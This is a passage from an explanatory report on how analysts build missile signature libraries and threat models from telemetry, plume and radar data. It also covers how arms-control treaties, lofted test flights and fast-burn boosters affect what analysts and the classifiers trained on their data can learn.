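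Telemetry helps with this, but the analyst has no key to which channel carries which measurement. An engineer quoted in Bernard (2004), in *Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented." A 1964 article by a CIA analyst, Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, explains how to make sense of them. The analyst first looks for a channel that behaves like acceleration. If a stage has constant thrust F, starts with mass M and burns propellant at a constant rate q, its acceleration at time t after ignition is

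a = F / (M − qt)

Dividing the top and bottom by q and rearranging gives

a × (K₁ − t) = K₂, where K₁ = M/q and K₂ = F/q

A channel that fits this curve is probably acceleration. Small disturbances in it should also appear in the channel for engine pressure, which helps the analyst identify that one too. Engine shutdown can also help identify channels, because the pressures in the fuel system drop to zero in less than a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop.

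K₁ is the time at which the stage would have burned away its entire mass. In Brandwein's example, the second stage burns from 105 to 250 seconds, and extending its acceleration curve gives infinite acceleration at 308 seconds. The stage therefore burned propellant for 145 seconds and had 58 seconds' worth of mass left at burnout, so the empty stage and everything it carried weighed 58/145, or 40 per cent, as much as the propellant it had burned. The analyst can work this out without knowing the weight of any part of the missile.

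The analyst needs other clues to find the actual size. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. The pipe that runs past the lower tank vibrates like an organ pipe, and its pitch indicates the tank's length. Level sensors give the ratio of oxidiser to fuel, which narrows the choice of propellants. The analyst calculates the propellant mass from the size of the tanks and the density of the propellants, then divides it by burn time to get q. Multiplying q by K₁ gives the stage's initial mass, and multiplying it by K₂ gives the thrust.

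Some of these methods assume that foreign missiles resemble American ones. Brandwein describes a curve, fitted to US engines, that relates thrust to how fast the pressure falls at shutdown. Analysts had estimated the thrust of some Soviet engines in other ways, and those engines fell on the same curve, which was good evidence for using it. But the curve gave only a rough estimate of thrust, and an engine of a really new design might not follow it. All these methods also need readable telemetry, which a testing country can encrypt.

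### From flight record to threat model

The next step is to turn sensor readings into a description that does not depend on where the sensor was. For a small, distant plume, the standard relation is

J = E × R² / τ

where J is the plume's brightness at the source, E is the energy reaching each unit of the sensor's area per second, R is the distance, and τ is the fraction of the radiation that gets through the atmosphere. Calculating J throughout the boost phase gives the brightness curve. The distance comes from the trajectory, so an error there changes the curve as well. If an analyst assumes that 80 per cent of the radiation got through when only 60 per cent did, the estimated brightness will be a quarter too low.

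A radar signature records how an object's echo changes over time, which depends on the object's size, shape and motion. Analysts can compare radar and plume records with the missile's telemetry. If the telemetry shows a stage shutting down as the plume fades, they know what caused the fading.

Two US centres do most of this analysis. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) in Ohio released the government's unclassified survey of foreign ballistic and cruise missiles on behalf of a committee of missile analysts, according to its *NASIC, DIBMAC release unclassified missile assessment* (2021). The Missile and Space Intelligence Center (MSIC) in Alabama, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, covers ballistic missiles, air defences, anti-tank weapons and anti-satellite systems. The foreign ballistic missiles that the agency's *MSIC Overview* (2025) singles out, such as the Scud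 B and Iraq's Al Hussein, are short-range.

MSIC combines telemetry and measured signatures with imagery, intercepted communications, reports from human sources, open publications and captured equipment. It uses modelling and simulation to work out how a weapon works, how well it performs and how to defeat it. In December 2025 the centre described "exponential growth" in the volume and complexity of foreign systems, and listed a further shift towards China among its major changes. It was also reorganising its workforce, with an uncertain outcome, and planning a large modelling and computing building, though more computing power cannot replace missing data from flights that nobody recorded.

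The threat model lets engineers calculate what a sensor would record on flights that never took place. Arnold Air Force Base has described how its engineers do this for surface-to-air missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. They anchor a model of hot-gas physics and radiation to measured signatures, then use it to fill in the gaps between measurements. The US missile defence programme has similar tools for larger missiles. They simulate plumes, trails, wakes and body heating from launch to re-entry, according to the *PRSM Product Sheet* (2012).

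According to that document, engineers need the tools to study conditions "beyond pre-existing experimental measurement databases." Simulating those conditions is riskier than filling gaps between measurements, because there may be no nearby measurement to reveal a mistake. To produce training examples, developers can vary the simulated missile's payload, launch site and flight path, along with the weather and viewing angle. Each run has a correct label for the simulated missile, but that missile may differ from the real one.

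### The loss of the Iranian listening posts

The CIA had two telemetry stations in northern Iran, code-named TACKSMAN. The second, established in 1964, was much closer than other US stations to Tyuratam, the Soviet launch site now usually called Baikonur. The Iranian revolution closed both in 1979.

Collectors near the Kamchatka peninsula could still observe the end of many tests, but the Iranian stations had been well placed to pick up signals from the beginning. Losing those stations therefore mainly affected the data that analysts used to estimate staging, thrust and burn time. Infrared satellites could still record plumes, but analysts had less information to help interpret the recordings.

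Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984 (The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80*, 1979). He expected the United States to regain enough capability to verify the planned SALT II arms treaty in about a year. Each new Soviet intercontinental missile would need about 20 flight tests over several years, so the United States could miss some and still judge the programme. Administration sources disclosed that the United States had tracked two recent Soviet tests, including one of a giant SS-18, without data from Iran (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*).

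Brown's argument was reasonable for a treaty that mainly limited the number and type of missiles, but it is weaker for a signature library, which needs detailed measurements of the boost phase. Tracking a missile from Tyuratam to Kamchatka does not show that anyone received its early telemetry.

Officials considered using U-2R and WB-57F aircraft as substitutes. Sources told the Daily News that a new reconnaissance satellite would fill the gap but would not be operational for another four or five years. In 1981 the American press reported that the United States and China were jointly running listening stations in western China. It is not publicly known whether or when these measures together restored everything the Iranian sites had provided.

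Politics had disrupted collection before. The United States had left its station in Pakistan by 1970, and Turkey suspended operations for three years from 1975 after a US arms embargo. A missile tested mostly during such a gap could have much less data in the library than an equally dangerous one tested a few years earlier.

### What ten flights can prove

Suppose analysts have good data from ten flights of a missile, and none departs from what their threat model predicts. The method that bounds a false alarm rate also bounds r, the chance of a surprise on any one flight, if the flights are independent:

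r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Analysts might realistically have good data on ten flights from a programme, half of the 20 that Brown expected. If none of the ten surprises them, they can rule out only surprise rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Flights without a surprise | Highest surprise rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
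| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A small sample also gives a poor estimate of normal variation. If burn times follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured from ten flights. If the library's limits are too narrow, they will exclude ordinary examples of a known missile, and if they are too wide, they will include other types.

The calculation also assumes that wartime flights will resemble the tests. Soviet test missiles often flew east from Tyuratam to Kamchatka, but in an attack on the United States, most missiles would have launched from other sites and flown over the Arctic. Designers change a missile during development, so the earliest recordings may be of a version that never entered service. Analysts also learn less from ten flights from one launch pad in similar weather than from ten under varied conditions.

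### How a mistake spreads

Brandwein warned that in telemetry analysis "an erroneous conclusion will propagate errors". Suppose that, in the calculation above, an analyst calibrates the acceleration channel 5 per cent too high. For a given sloshing rate, the calculated tank diameter is proportional to acceleration, so it is also 5 per cent too large. This makes the tank's cross-section, the propellant mass and the flow rate q about 10 per cent too large. K₂ is also 5 per cent too high, so the thrust, K₂ × q, is almost 16 per cent too high. A plume simulation that uses these figures will have too much exhaust in every run.

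Adding more runs does not help. Say a threat model gives a burn time of 180 seconds and developers vary it with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, but the real missile burns for 200. If b is the analyst's error, σ the spread of the simulations and n their number, the typical error of the simulated average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

With these invented figures, the error is about 20 seconds whether developers run 100 simulations or 10,000. Only about three in 100,000 simulated launches would burn for 200 seconds or longer. A classifier could score almost perfectly on held-back simulations and still misclassify the real missile.

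There is little public evidence of such mistakes, because governments rarely release both an estimate and the measurements that later corrected it. The clearest case of a deployed missile behaving differently from what defenders had prepared for is Iraq's Al Hussein in 1991, but the unexpected behavior came at the end of the flight and does not show that anyone had misjudged the plume.

Analysts have also been unsure what kind of missile they were looking at. In the 1960s, US satellites photographed Soviet launch sites of the "Tallinn System", but analysts were uncertain which missile the sites were for and whether it could shoot down ballistic missiles (Manteuffel, *An enigma behind the curtain*). It turned out to be an anti-aircraft missile. In a case outside missile work, US officials who visited a Soviet laser site in 1989 found a relatively low-power system, nothing like the one in earlier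 intelligence reports (The Space Review, *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*).

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some measured flights out of the threat model and testing the classifier on those. With only ten flights, though, each one they hold back leaves analysts less data for building the model. Developers can also train the classifier on several threat models from teams that interpreted the evidence separately, which helps most when the teams disagree about thrust or burn time. If all the teams rely on the same badly calibrated recording, they may agree and still be wrong.

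## How states conceal what their missile tests reveal

A state that tests a missile controls much of what foreign collectors can learn from the flight. It can leave different gaps in their data by encrypting the missile's radio signals, flying it on an unusual path, giving it an unrepresentative payload or leaving a capability untested until war.

### What telemetry carries

START I, the 1991 US-Soviet arms treaty, defined telemetry as any data a missile generates during a test flight and either broadcasts or records for later recovery, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The tester's engineers need this data because they may never recover the missile, and without it they could not tell why a flight failed.

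The signal is a stream of bits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a missile's equipment usually groups bits into words and words into frames, and a unique pattern of bits marks where each frame begins or ends. One word might carry the missile's acceleration and another the command to release a warhead.

Encryption scrambles a missile's telemetry for everyone without the key, so the tester's own engineers can still read all of it. It can hide the missile's performance from the designers of an opponent's defences, and can also hide a treaty breach. A tester can also conceal the data by jamming the signal, sending it in a narrow beam, or storing the measurements in a capsule that its crews recover after the flight.

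### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting telemetry does not change a missile's plume or radar return, so satellites can still record the brightness curve and radars can still track the stages and warheads. The recordings that go directly into a signature library are therefore nearly as good as before. Encryption degrades the threat model more, because analysts build it partly from measurements made inside the missile.

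Analysts can replace some of those measurements with outside ones, at a loss of precision. To estimate acceleration from tracking data, they need at least three positions. If each position has a random error of σ and the positions are Δt seconds apart, the error in acceleration is

√6 × σ / Δt²

If positions are measured five seconds apart with errors of 50 metres, the error in the calculated acceleration is about 4.9 metres per second squared, or half the acceleration of gravity. Spacing the positions 20 seconds apart cuts the error to about 0.3, but blurs brief events, such as one stage shutting down and the next igniting. Combining many positions also reduces the error. Analysts have no good outside substitute for readings of tank levels and pump speeds, so they have to guess at these quantities, which they once used to work out a missile's true mass and thrust.

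Encrypting telemetry harms a trained model most where its developers rely on simulation. If a satellite has recorded a missile's plume ten times, the model can learn from those recordings even if no one could read the telemetry. But without the telemetry, simulations of launches with other payloads or from other sites will be less accurate.

### SALT II and the Soviet dispute

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, was the first to limit the encryption of telemetry. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists allows each side to encrypt telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty."

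That exception mattered because other articles set limits that were hard to check from outside. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, and it had to be light. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any penetration aids (devices for defeating a defence). In the worked example of a badly calibrated acceleration channel, a 5 per cent error led to an error of almost 16 per cent in thrust, so verifying these limits required very good data.

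The Soviet Union declared one new missile, the SS-24, and described another, the SS-25, as a permitted modernisation of the old SS-13. The United States considered the SS-25 a second new type. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet encryption was hindering verification. Soviet negotiators replied that they were hiding nothing the treaty required, and asked which measurements the Americans needed. The Americans declined to answer because a list would have revealed what they could intercept and understand.

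SALT II never entered into force, though both governments had said they would respect it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing the SS-25 and the encryption among other violations. It is unclear from the public record how much the encryption impeded verification. The treaty's rule on encryption was weak in any case, because applying it meant discussing intelligence capabilities, which neither side would do.

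### START I's near-total ban

START I replaced that judgement with a plain ban. Article X required a tester to broadcast all the measurements it made on board, and banned encryption, jamming, narrow-beam transmission and data capsules, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*. The tester also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast after each test. The original deadline was 50 days, and a later agreement extended it to 65, according to the protocol text from the Federation of American Scientists.

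The tester had to explain only some of the channels on the tapes. According to the treaty analysis, it had to identify the channels, and give the conversion factors, that the other side needed to determine acceleration and the times when stages separated and warheads were released. It also had to supply an acceleration profile for the whole powered flight. In the 1960s, CIA analysts had needed considerable ingenuity just to find the acceleration channel. The tester could give other channels a bare designator with no description, so the analysts' older work of inferring what each channel measured kept some of its value.

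As an exception, each side could encapsulate or encrypt measurements on up to eleven tests a year, but not to hide how the rocket stages worked. A test that used both methods counted twice. The protocol allowed encryption only for data from the front section after it had separated, and only on tests of retired or former missile types and on two tests a year of one existing type. Encapsulation was meant for the part of re-entry when hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio signals.

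Article IX of START I also barred the parties from concealing, during tests, which missile belonged to which launcher. This rule helped analysts label their recordings with the correct missile type. Without these labels, the recordings would be of little use for training a classifier to identify missile types.

The treaty let the tester choose what to measure, so it could not guarantee that the tapes would include any particular measurement. Still, while it was in force, from December 1994 to December 2009, the parties had better data on each other's rocket stages than they could have got from interception alone.

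### New START and its end

During talks on the successor treaty, New START, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry. Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so Russia had more to reveal. It also feared the data would help American missile defences. The United States needed the data less than before, because New START counted deployed warheads and launchers but did not limit throw-weight.

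The compromise was to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. Under the telemetry annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a party could not encrypt telemetry on a launch it was considering for exchange, and had to announce the frequencies beforehand. On every other launch it could use "any method of denying access". The annex excluded data from re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down.

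The parties shared telemetry from the part of the flight most useful for modelling plumes. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, which oversaw the treaty, agreed that the shared telemetry should run from first-stage ignition to the command that separated the payload from the final stage, which covers nearly the whole boost phase. The commission agreed to this on the same day as its *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012).

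The two sides agreed to exchange data on only one 2012 launch each, however, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The Daily Signal, in an opinion article critical of the treaty, called a single exchange a year a bad precedent when Russia was building several new missiles. Each country chose which of its own launches to share, and it already knew how they had gone because the exchange covered the previous year's flights. It could share data from a routine flight of an old missile and keep a new missile's data encrypted. A model built on such data would have good information mainly about familiar missile types.

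Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States withheld its telemetry from 1 June because, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Russia would not meet to agree on the number of launches. The United States kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notices reduce the risk of a false alarm, but also give collectors time to get into position.

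New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue.

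On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say that a formal arms control dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

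As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits how much telemetry Russia or the United States may encrypt. The earlier treaties that did never bound China, India or North Korea. It is not publicly known how much of its telemetry Russia now encrypts.

### Lofted flights

A tester can also change the flight itself, which affects data that encryption does not protect. In October 2024, North Korea fired its Hwasong-19 intercontinental missile almost straight up, on what is called a lofted trajectory. North Korea reported that the missile climbed to 7,687 kilometres, came down about 1,000 kilometres away and flew for 86 minutes. An unpowered flight to that height and distance would take about 83 minutes, so the announced figures are consistent once the powered ascent is added.

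The table compares that flight with an efficient one to a target 10,000 kilometres away. The re-entry figures and those for the efficient flight come from a simple calculation that ignores the Earth's rotation.

| | Hwasong-19 test | Ordinary 10,000 km flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point | 7,687 km | About 1,300 km |
| Flight time | 86 minutes | About 32 minutes |
| Speed at re-entry | About 8.2 km/s | About 7.1 km/s |
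| Angle of descent from horizontal | About 86° | About 22° |
| Path through the lowest 100 km of air | About 100 km | About 260 km |

The largest differences are at the end of the flight. For a re-entry vehicle that falls without steering, a standard approximation for the greatest deceleration is

a = v² × sin γ / (2eH)

where v is the speed at re-entry, γ is the angle of descent, e is about 2.718, and H is the height over which the air thins by a factor of e, roughly 7 kilometres. On these figures the lofted flight produces about three and a half times the peak deceleration of the ordinary one. The ordinary flight lasts longer in the air and, by a similar approximation, puts about a fifth more total heat into the vehicle's nose. Neither flight is simply a harder version of the other, so observers cannot read off how the vehicle would look, or whether it would survive, on the way to a distant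 city.

Lofting affects the boost phase much less. The same motors burn the same propellant, and satellites record the plume. But a lofted missile climbs into thin air sooner and gains little horizontal distance, so its brightness and motion over time differ from those of a missile heading for North America. This is mainly a covariate shift, and engineers can correct part of it by simulating the known motors on a flatter path.

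North Korea probably avoids testing intercontinental missiles at full range more because of geography than secrecy, though the test data are biased either way. It has no room to fly one that far without crossing other countries or dropping stages near them. It sent shorter-range missiles over Japan in 2017 and 2022, and Japan protested each time.

### Inland tests and unrepresentative payloads

China has tested most of its long-range missiles by flying them from launch sites in the east and centre of the country to deserts in the west, a distance far shorter than an intercontinental missile's range. To keep a missile inside its borders, China has to loft it, shorten its burn, load less propellant or add weight. If it shortens the burn, the last part of the brightness curve is missing from every recording. Re-entry also happens deep inside China, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that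 would watch an ocean impact at close range.

SALT II required the United States and the Soviet Union to give advance notice of intercontinental missile launches, but exempted single launches that stayed within a country's own territory.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres from the island of Hainan into the South Pacific, its first such test over the Pacific since 1980. China warned several governments beforehand and said that the missile carried a dummy warhead. Foreign collectors could therefore prepare to record a full-range flight, though what they obtained is not publicly known. They could learn little about the missile's normal variation from one flight. Even if that flight contained no surprise, the surprise rate could plausibly be as high as 95 per cent, by the same method that gave a limit of 26 per cent for ten flights. China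 also does not base its intercontinental missile force on Hainan, so a model should not learn to associate that launch point with this type of missile.

Test payloads can also mislead. A test missile carries instruments in place of nuclear warheads, and it may carry fewer re-entry vehicles than it would in war. SALT II explicitly let both sides test missiles with fewer re-entry vehicles or penetration aids than the maximum, even when that cut the throw-weight by more than 5 per cent.

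Testing a missile with a lighter payload can change its flight considerably. In an old CIA example of telemetry analysis, a second stage had 40 units of mass left for every 100 units of propellant it burned. Suppose the tester removes 10 of those 40 units from the payload. The stage's speed gain is proportional to the logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass, so it rises from ln(140/40) to ln(130/30), or by 17 per cent. Acceleration at burnout rises by a third. The plume hardly changes, because the motor is the same. A model that had learned from such tests to identify missiles by plume and acceleration together might misidentify this one in wartime, when the full payload would make it accelerate more slowly.

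### Wartime reserve modes

Some behaviour may never appear in a test that outsiders can observe. The US military uses the term "wartime reserve modes" for equipment features and procedures that it holds back because they work better if an opponent has not seen them. The standard examples are electronic, such as a radar frequency that crews never use in peacetime or a jamming signal that has never been broadcast in the open.

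Applying the idea to ballistic missiles is mostly inference. A missile's guidance software could hold a flight path that its owner has never flown, or instructions to release its payload in an untried order. Governments would be unlikely to confirm this. Other equipment has reserve modes, so it is plausible that missiles do too, but this does not show how common they are in missiles or whether any particular missile has one.

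A detector's training data contains no recordings of a reserve mode, and analysts may not know that anything is missing. Observed flights alone put no limit on how the missile could behave in that mode, but the missile's hardware limits what a reserve mode can change. Software can alter the missile's path but can't replace its rocket motor, so its plume should still be much like the recorded one. The most likely errors are in predicting where the missile is going and how many warheads it carries, which would damage attack characterisation more than launch detection.

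### India's nuclear tests in 1998

The best-documented case of a state planning its activity around known surveillance involves nuclear tests. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India did not test. Indian officials also learned something about what the satellites could see.

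Engineers preparing India's nuclear tests of May 1998 did much of their work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same spots by morning, so that pictures taken on different days looked alike, according to later accounts from people involved. They knew roughly when imaging satellites would pass overhead. The United States learned of the tests only after India's prime minister announced them. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah faulted both the collection of intelligence and analysts' assumption that India's new government would act as an American one would in its place.

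A missile tester could use similar timing to avoid imaging satellites, or a ship or aircraft that has to travel to the scene. This would not work against the warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which watch continuously. India's success is therefore better evidence that a state can hide preparations and new hardware than that it can hide a launch. Hidden preparations could still affect a signature library, because analysts who miss them may have no close-range collectors in place when the missile flies.

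### What concealment costs the tester

A state can encrypt its test data and still use it, but if it changes or omits a test, it loses the same data as its opponent. If a missile succeeds in all ten of its test flights, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it is at least 74 per cent reliable. The flights provide even less evidence about a trajectory or mode that none of them used. North Korea's engineers can't be sure from lofted flights that a warhead would survive an ordinary re-entry. Ground tests and simulation help, but the tester's simulations can be wrong for the same reasons as the defender's.

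A simple comparison shows when holding something back is worthwhile. Let r be the chance that a missile works in its tested mode and s the chance that a working missile gets past the defences. Let r′ and s′ be the same chances for the hidden mode. The hidden mode is better only if

r′ × s′ > r × s

If the tested mode is 90 per cent reliable and the hidden one 70 per cent, the hidden mode has to raise the chance of getting through by at least 29 per cent to compensate. When that chance is already close to 1, as it probably is for a large Russian attack on the United States, no hidden mode can do that. A state with few missiles facing a capable defence has more to gain from using a hidden mode, though missile failures would also hurt it most.

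Secrecy also weakens deterrence, which depends on opponents believing that the missile works. North Korea publishes the height and duration of its flights, and China released photographs of its 2024 launch. A state that wants to impress an opponent without helping the opponent's analysts can fly the missile openly and encrypt the telemetry, but any satellite in view can still record the plume.

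## Fast-burn boosters and infrared launch detection

Missile designers can make a booster burn out sooner, though they cannot hide its plume from a warning satellite. An intercontinental missile normally burns for about three to five minutes, and a fast-burn booster would do the same job in roughly one. The satellite would collect far fewer measurements, and a trained model would have to identify the missile from a short record unlike those in its training data.

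### What the satellite measures

Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly in two infrared bands, at wavelengths of about 2.5 to 3 and 4 to 5 micrometres. Solid-fuel exhaust also contains glowing particles of aluminium oxide, which add radiation between the bands. The fullest public account of these signals is the *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004). The American Physical Society (APS), a professional body of physicists, first released it in 2003.

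Engineers tuned the detectors on the Defense Support Program satellites to wavelengths that cold water vapour absorbs. The vapour darkens the background by blocking most of the light from the ground, but it also hides a missile until it has climbed above most of the vapour. Barton and colleagues estimate that these satellites could detect a large rocket by an altitude of 10 kilometres. A sensor using a clearer band could detect missiles at lower altitudes if its software could distinguish them from the brighter ground. Cloud would then limit how early it could detect a launch, but dense cloud is rare above 7 kilometres. In the study's models, an ordinary solid-fuel missile reaches that height about 30 seconds after launch and a liquid-fuel one after about 45.

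At low altitude, unburnt hydrogen and carbon monoxide in a missile's exhaust catch fire in the surrounding air, which makes the plume much brighter. An intercontinental missile's plume is brightest at about 30 kilometres, where it can exceed a million watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle). The air then becomes too thin to sustain this burning, and brightness falls steeply to a trough at about 50 to 70 kilometres before partly recovering higher up.

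Staging adds sudden changes to this curve. The plume becomes much dimmer when one stage burns out and a smaller one ignites, and it disappears at final burnout. The timing of these drops shows how long each stage burned, which helps analysts identify the missile type.

In 2004 Barton and colleagues knew of no collection of plume data for the countries that worried US planners, none of which had yet tested an intercontinental missile. They warned against extrapolating from American rockets. North Korea has since flown several types of intercontinental missile, so US agencies probably have recordings of their plumes.

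### Burn times and burnout altitudes

Liquid-fuel missiles usually burn for longer and to higher altitudes than solid-fuel ones. *Booster Characteristics*, part of a 1984 background paper that the physicist Ashton Carter wrote for a research office of the US Congress, compares the Soviet SS-18 with the American MX. The liquid-fuel SS-18 burned for five minutes, until it reached 300 to 400 kilometres, while the solid-fuel MX burned for about three minutes and reached about 200 kilometres in that time.

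Later studies mostly used invented missiles with realistic properties. Barton and colleagues modelled burn times of 240 and 300 seconds for liquid-fuel missiles, 170 for solid-fuel missiles, and 130 for a fast-burn version. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) assumed 250 seconds for liquid fuel and 180 for solid. These figures agree well, but they are assumptions based on similar technology, so they do not confirm each other as two measurements would.

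APS's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) gives a reported burn time of about 289 seconds for North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15. It gives 170 seconds for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, a figure taken from one of the 2003 study's models.

| Missile | Fuel | Burn time | Burnout altitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | Liquid | About 300 s | 300–400 km | US description of a deployed missile |
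| Hwasong-15 | Liquid | About 289 s | Not given | Outside analysis after a 2017 flight |
| MX | Solid | About 180 s | About 200 km | US missile |
| Hwasong-18 | Solid | 170 s | Not given | Borrowed from a generic model |
| APS fast-burn model | Solid | 130 s | Not given | Invented for the study |
| Fast-burn proposal of the 1980s | Solid | Under 60 s | 80–90 km | Design studies |

### Why designers proposed fast burn

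Designers proposed fast burn to defeat boost-phase interception, which means destroying a missile while its engines are still running. A shorter burn gives an interceptor less time to reach the missile. A missile that burns out inside the atmosphere is also safe from some of the beam weapons the United States was studying in the 1980s, because those beams cannot penetrate the air.

According to *Booster Characteristics*, studies for the US Defense Department found that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute if it carried 25 per cent less payload. The MX carried ten warheads, so the cut would leave room for seven or eight. The air at 90 kilometres is too dense for very accurate warhead release, so a missile that needed precision would have to keep operating for another 10 to 15 seconds. The United States considered a fast-burn version of Midgetman, a small single-warhead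 missile, that would have burned out after 50 seconds at 80 kilometres. It cancelled Midgetman before deployment, and no state is publicly known to have flown an intercontinental missile with so short a burn.

Ordinary solid-fuel missiles are already very hard to intercept during boost. APS (2025) calculates that an orbital defence would need at least 400 interceptors to stop one liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, and at least 1,600 to stop one missile like the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Barton and colleagues judged defence against their 130-second missile practically impossible. A state facing weak or no boost-phase defence therefore has little reason to give up a quarter of its payload for a one-minute burn. That could change if the United States deployed the space-based interceptors in President Trump's Golden Dome plan.

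### Counting the looks

The Defense Support Program satellites scanned the Earth once every 10 seconds. If a missile burns for T seconds, first becomes visible t₀ seconds after launch, and the sensor looks every Δt seconds, the number of looks is about

n = (T − t₀) / Δt

An infrared sensor that scans every 10 seconds observes a liquid-fuel missile 25 or 26 times if the missile clears the clouds 45 seconds after launch and burns out at 300 seconds. A fast-burn missile accelerates harder and clears the clouds sooner. If it does so at 20 seconds and burns out at 70, the sensor observes it only five times.

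| Missile | Clears cloud | Looks, one every 10 s | Looks, one every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, 300 s burn | 45 s | 25 or 26 | 255 |
| Liquid fuel, 240 s burn | 45 s | 19 or 20 | 195 |
| Solid fuel, 170 s burn | 30 s | 14 | 140 |
| Fast burn, 70 s burn | 20 s (assumed) | 5 | 50 |

Software needs some of those looks just to confirm that a bright spot is a rocket. Barton and colleagues cite a model of a very cluttered scene in which sunlit cloud pushes about one pixel in 10,000 over a threshold of 6,000 watts per steradian. A warning satellite's view of the Earth contains roughly 30 million pixels of that size. If the whole view were that cluttered, each look would produce about 3,000 false bright spots.

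Software rejects most false detections when it links successive looks into tracks. Barton and colleagues estimate that a sensor that scans every 10 seconds needs three detections to confirm a solid-fuel missile and estimate its trajectory, but five or six for a slower liquid-fuel one. A fast-burn missile may therefore need fewer looks, because it moves farther between them. Even so, three of the five looks available during its burn would have passed before the software had a usable track.

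### Why detection may hold

A faster burn can make the plume brighter, because burning the same propellant in less time releases more energy each second. Cutting the burn from 170 to 70 seconds raises the average propellant flow 2.4 times. If the plume radiates the same share of the released energy in the sensor's band, its average brightness also rises 2.4 times.

This is an inference, because Barton and colleagues did not calculate how bright a fast-burn plume would be. They did find that a lower-thrust second stage is much dimmer than the first, which supports the inference. But the share of its energy that a plume radiates also changes with altitude. A fast-burn missile would use more of its propellant in the lower air, where the exhaust burns brightest, but its engines would still be running when it entered the trough in brightness. If it burned out at 80 to 90 kilometres, it would also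 have little time to brighten again.

An intercontinental missile's plume peaks at more than 160 times the 6,000-watt threshold. In the trough it may fall to about 3,000 watts, half the threshold, but software already tracking the missile can work with a weaker signal because it has to search only a few pixels.

A brightness threshold should therefore still detect a fast-burn missile, but a learned detector trained only on plumes that lasted at least two minutes might reject a one-minute plume.

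### Why typing and trajectory estimates degrade

Barton and colleagues' two solid-fuel models both burn for 170 seconds in total, but the second stage lasts 65 seconds in one and 60 in the other. A sensor that scans every 10 seconds can only place a staging event between two scans. It will record the 60-second stage correctly, but it will record the 65-second stage as 60 seconds half the time and 70 the other half, so it will often fail to tell the two missiles apart by second-stage burn time.

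If both missiles burn for a total of only 70 seconds, their second stages last about 27 and 25 seconds, and the scanner may record either one as 20 or 30. The shorter burn reduces the difference between the two types, while the time between the scanner's looks stays the same.

A short burn can also make an intercontinental missile look like a regional one. One of the study's regional missiles burns for 65 seconds and flies only 600 kilometres, so a model that relied heavily on burn time could mislabel an intercontinental missile that burns for 70 seconds. US warning rules single out this kind of event mistyping. A missile needs a speed of about 2.4 kilometres per second to fly 600 kilometres and about 7.2 to fly 12,000, so checking the label against a good speed measurement would catch the error.

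Good measurements of speed and acceleration also depend on the number of looks. The earlier formula for estimating acceleration from three positions extends to any number N of evenly spaced ones:

error in acceleration = (σ / Δt²) × √(720 / [N(N² − 1)(N² − 4)])

The formula assumes steady acceleration within a stage. Barton and colleagues put σ, the position error, at about 1 kilometre for the Defense Support Program. If a 300-second missile has two equal stages, the scanner gets about 15 looks at the second, and the acceleration error is about 0.3 metres per second squared. If the 70-second missile has three stages in the same proportions as the study's 130-second model, the scanner gets only two or three looks at the second stage. With three looks, the acceleration error is about 24 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the missile's average acceleration, and with two the scanner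 cannot measure acceleration.

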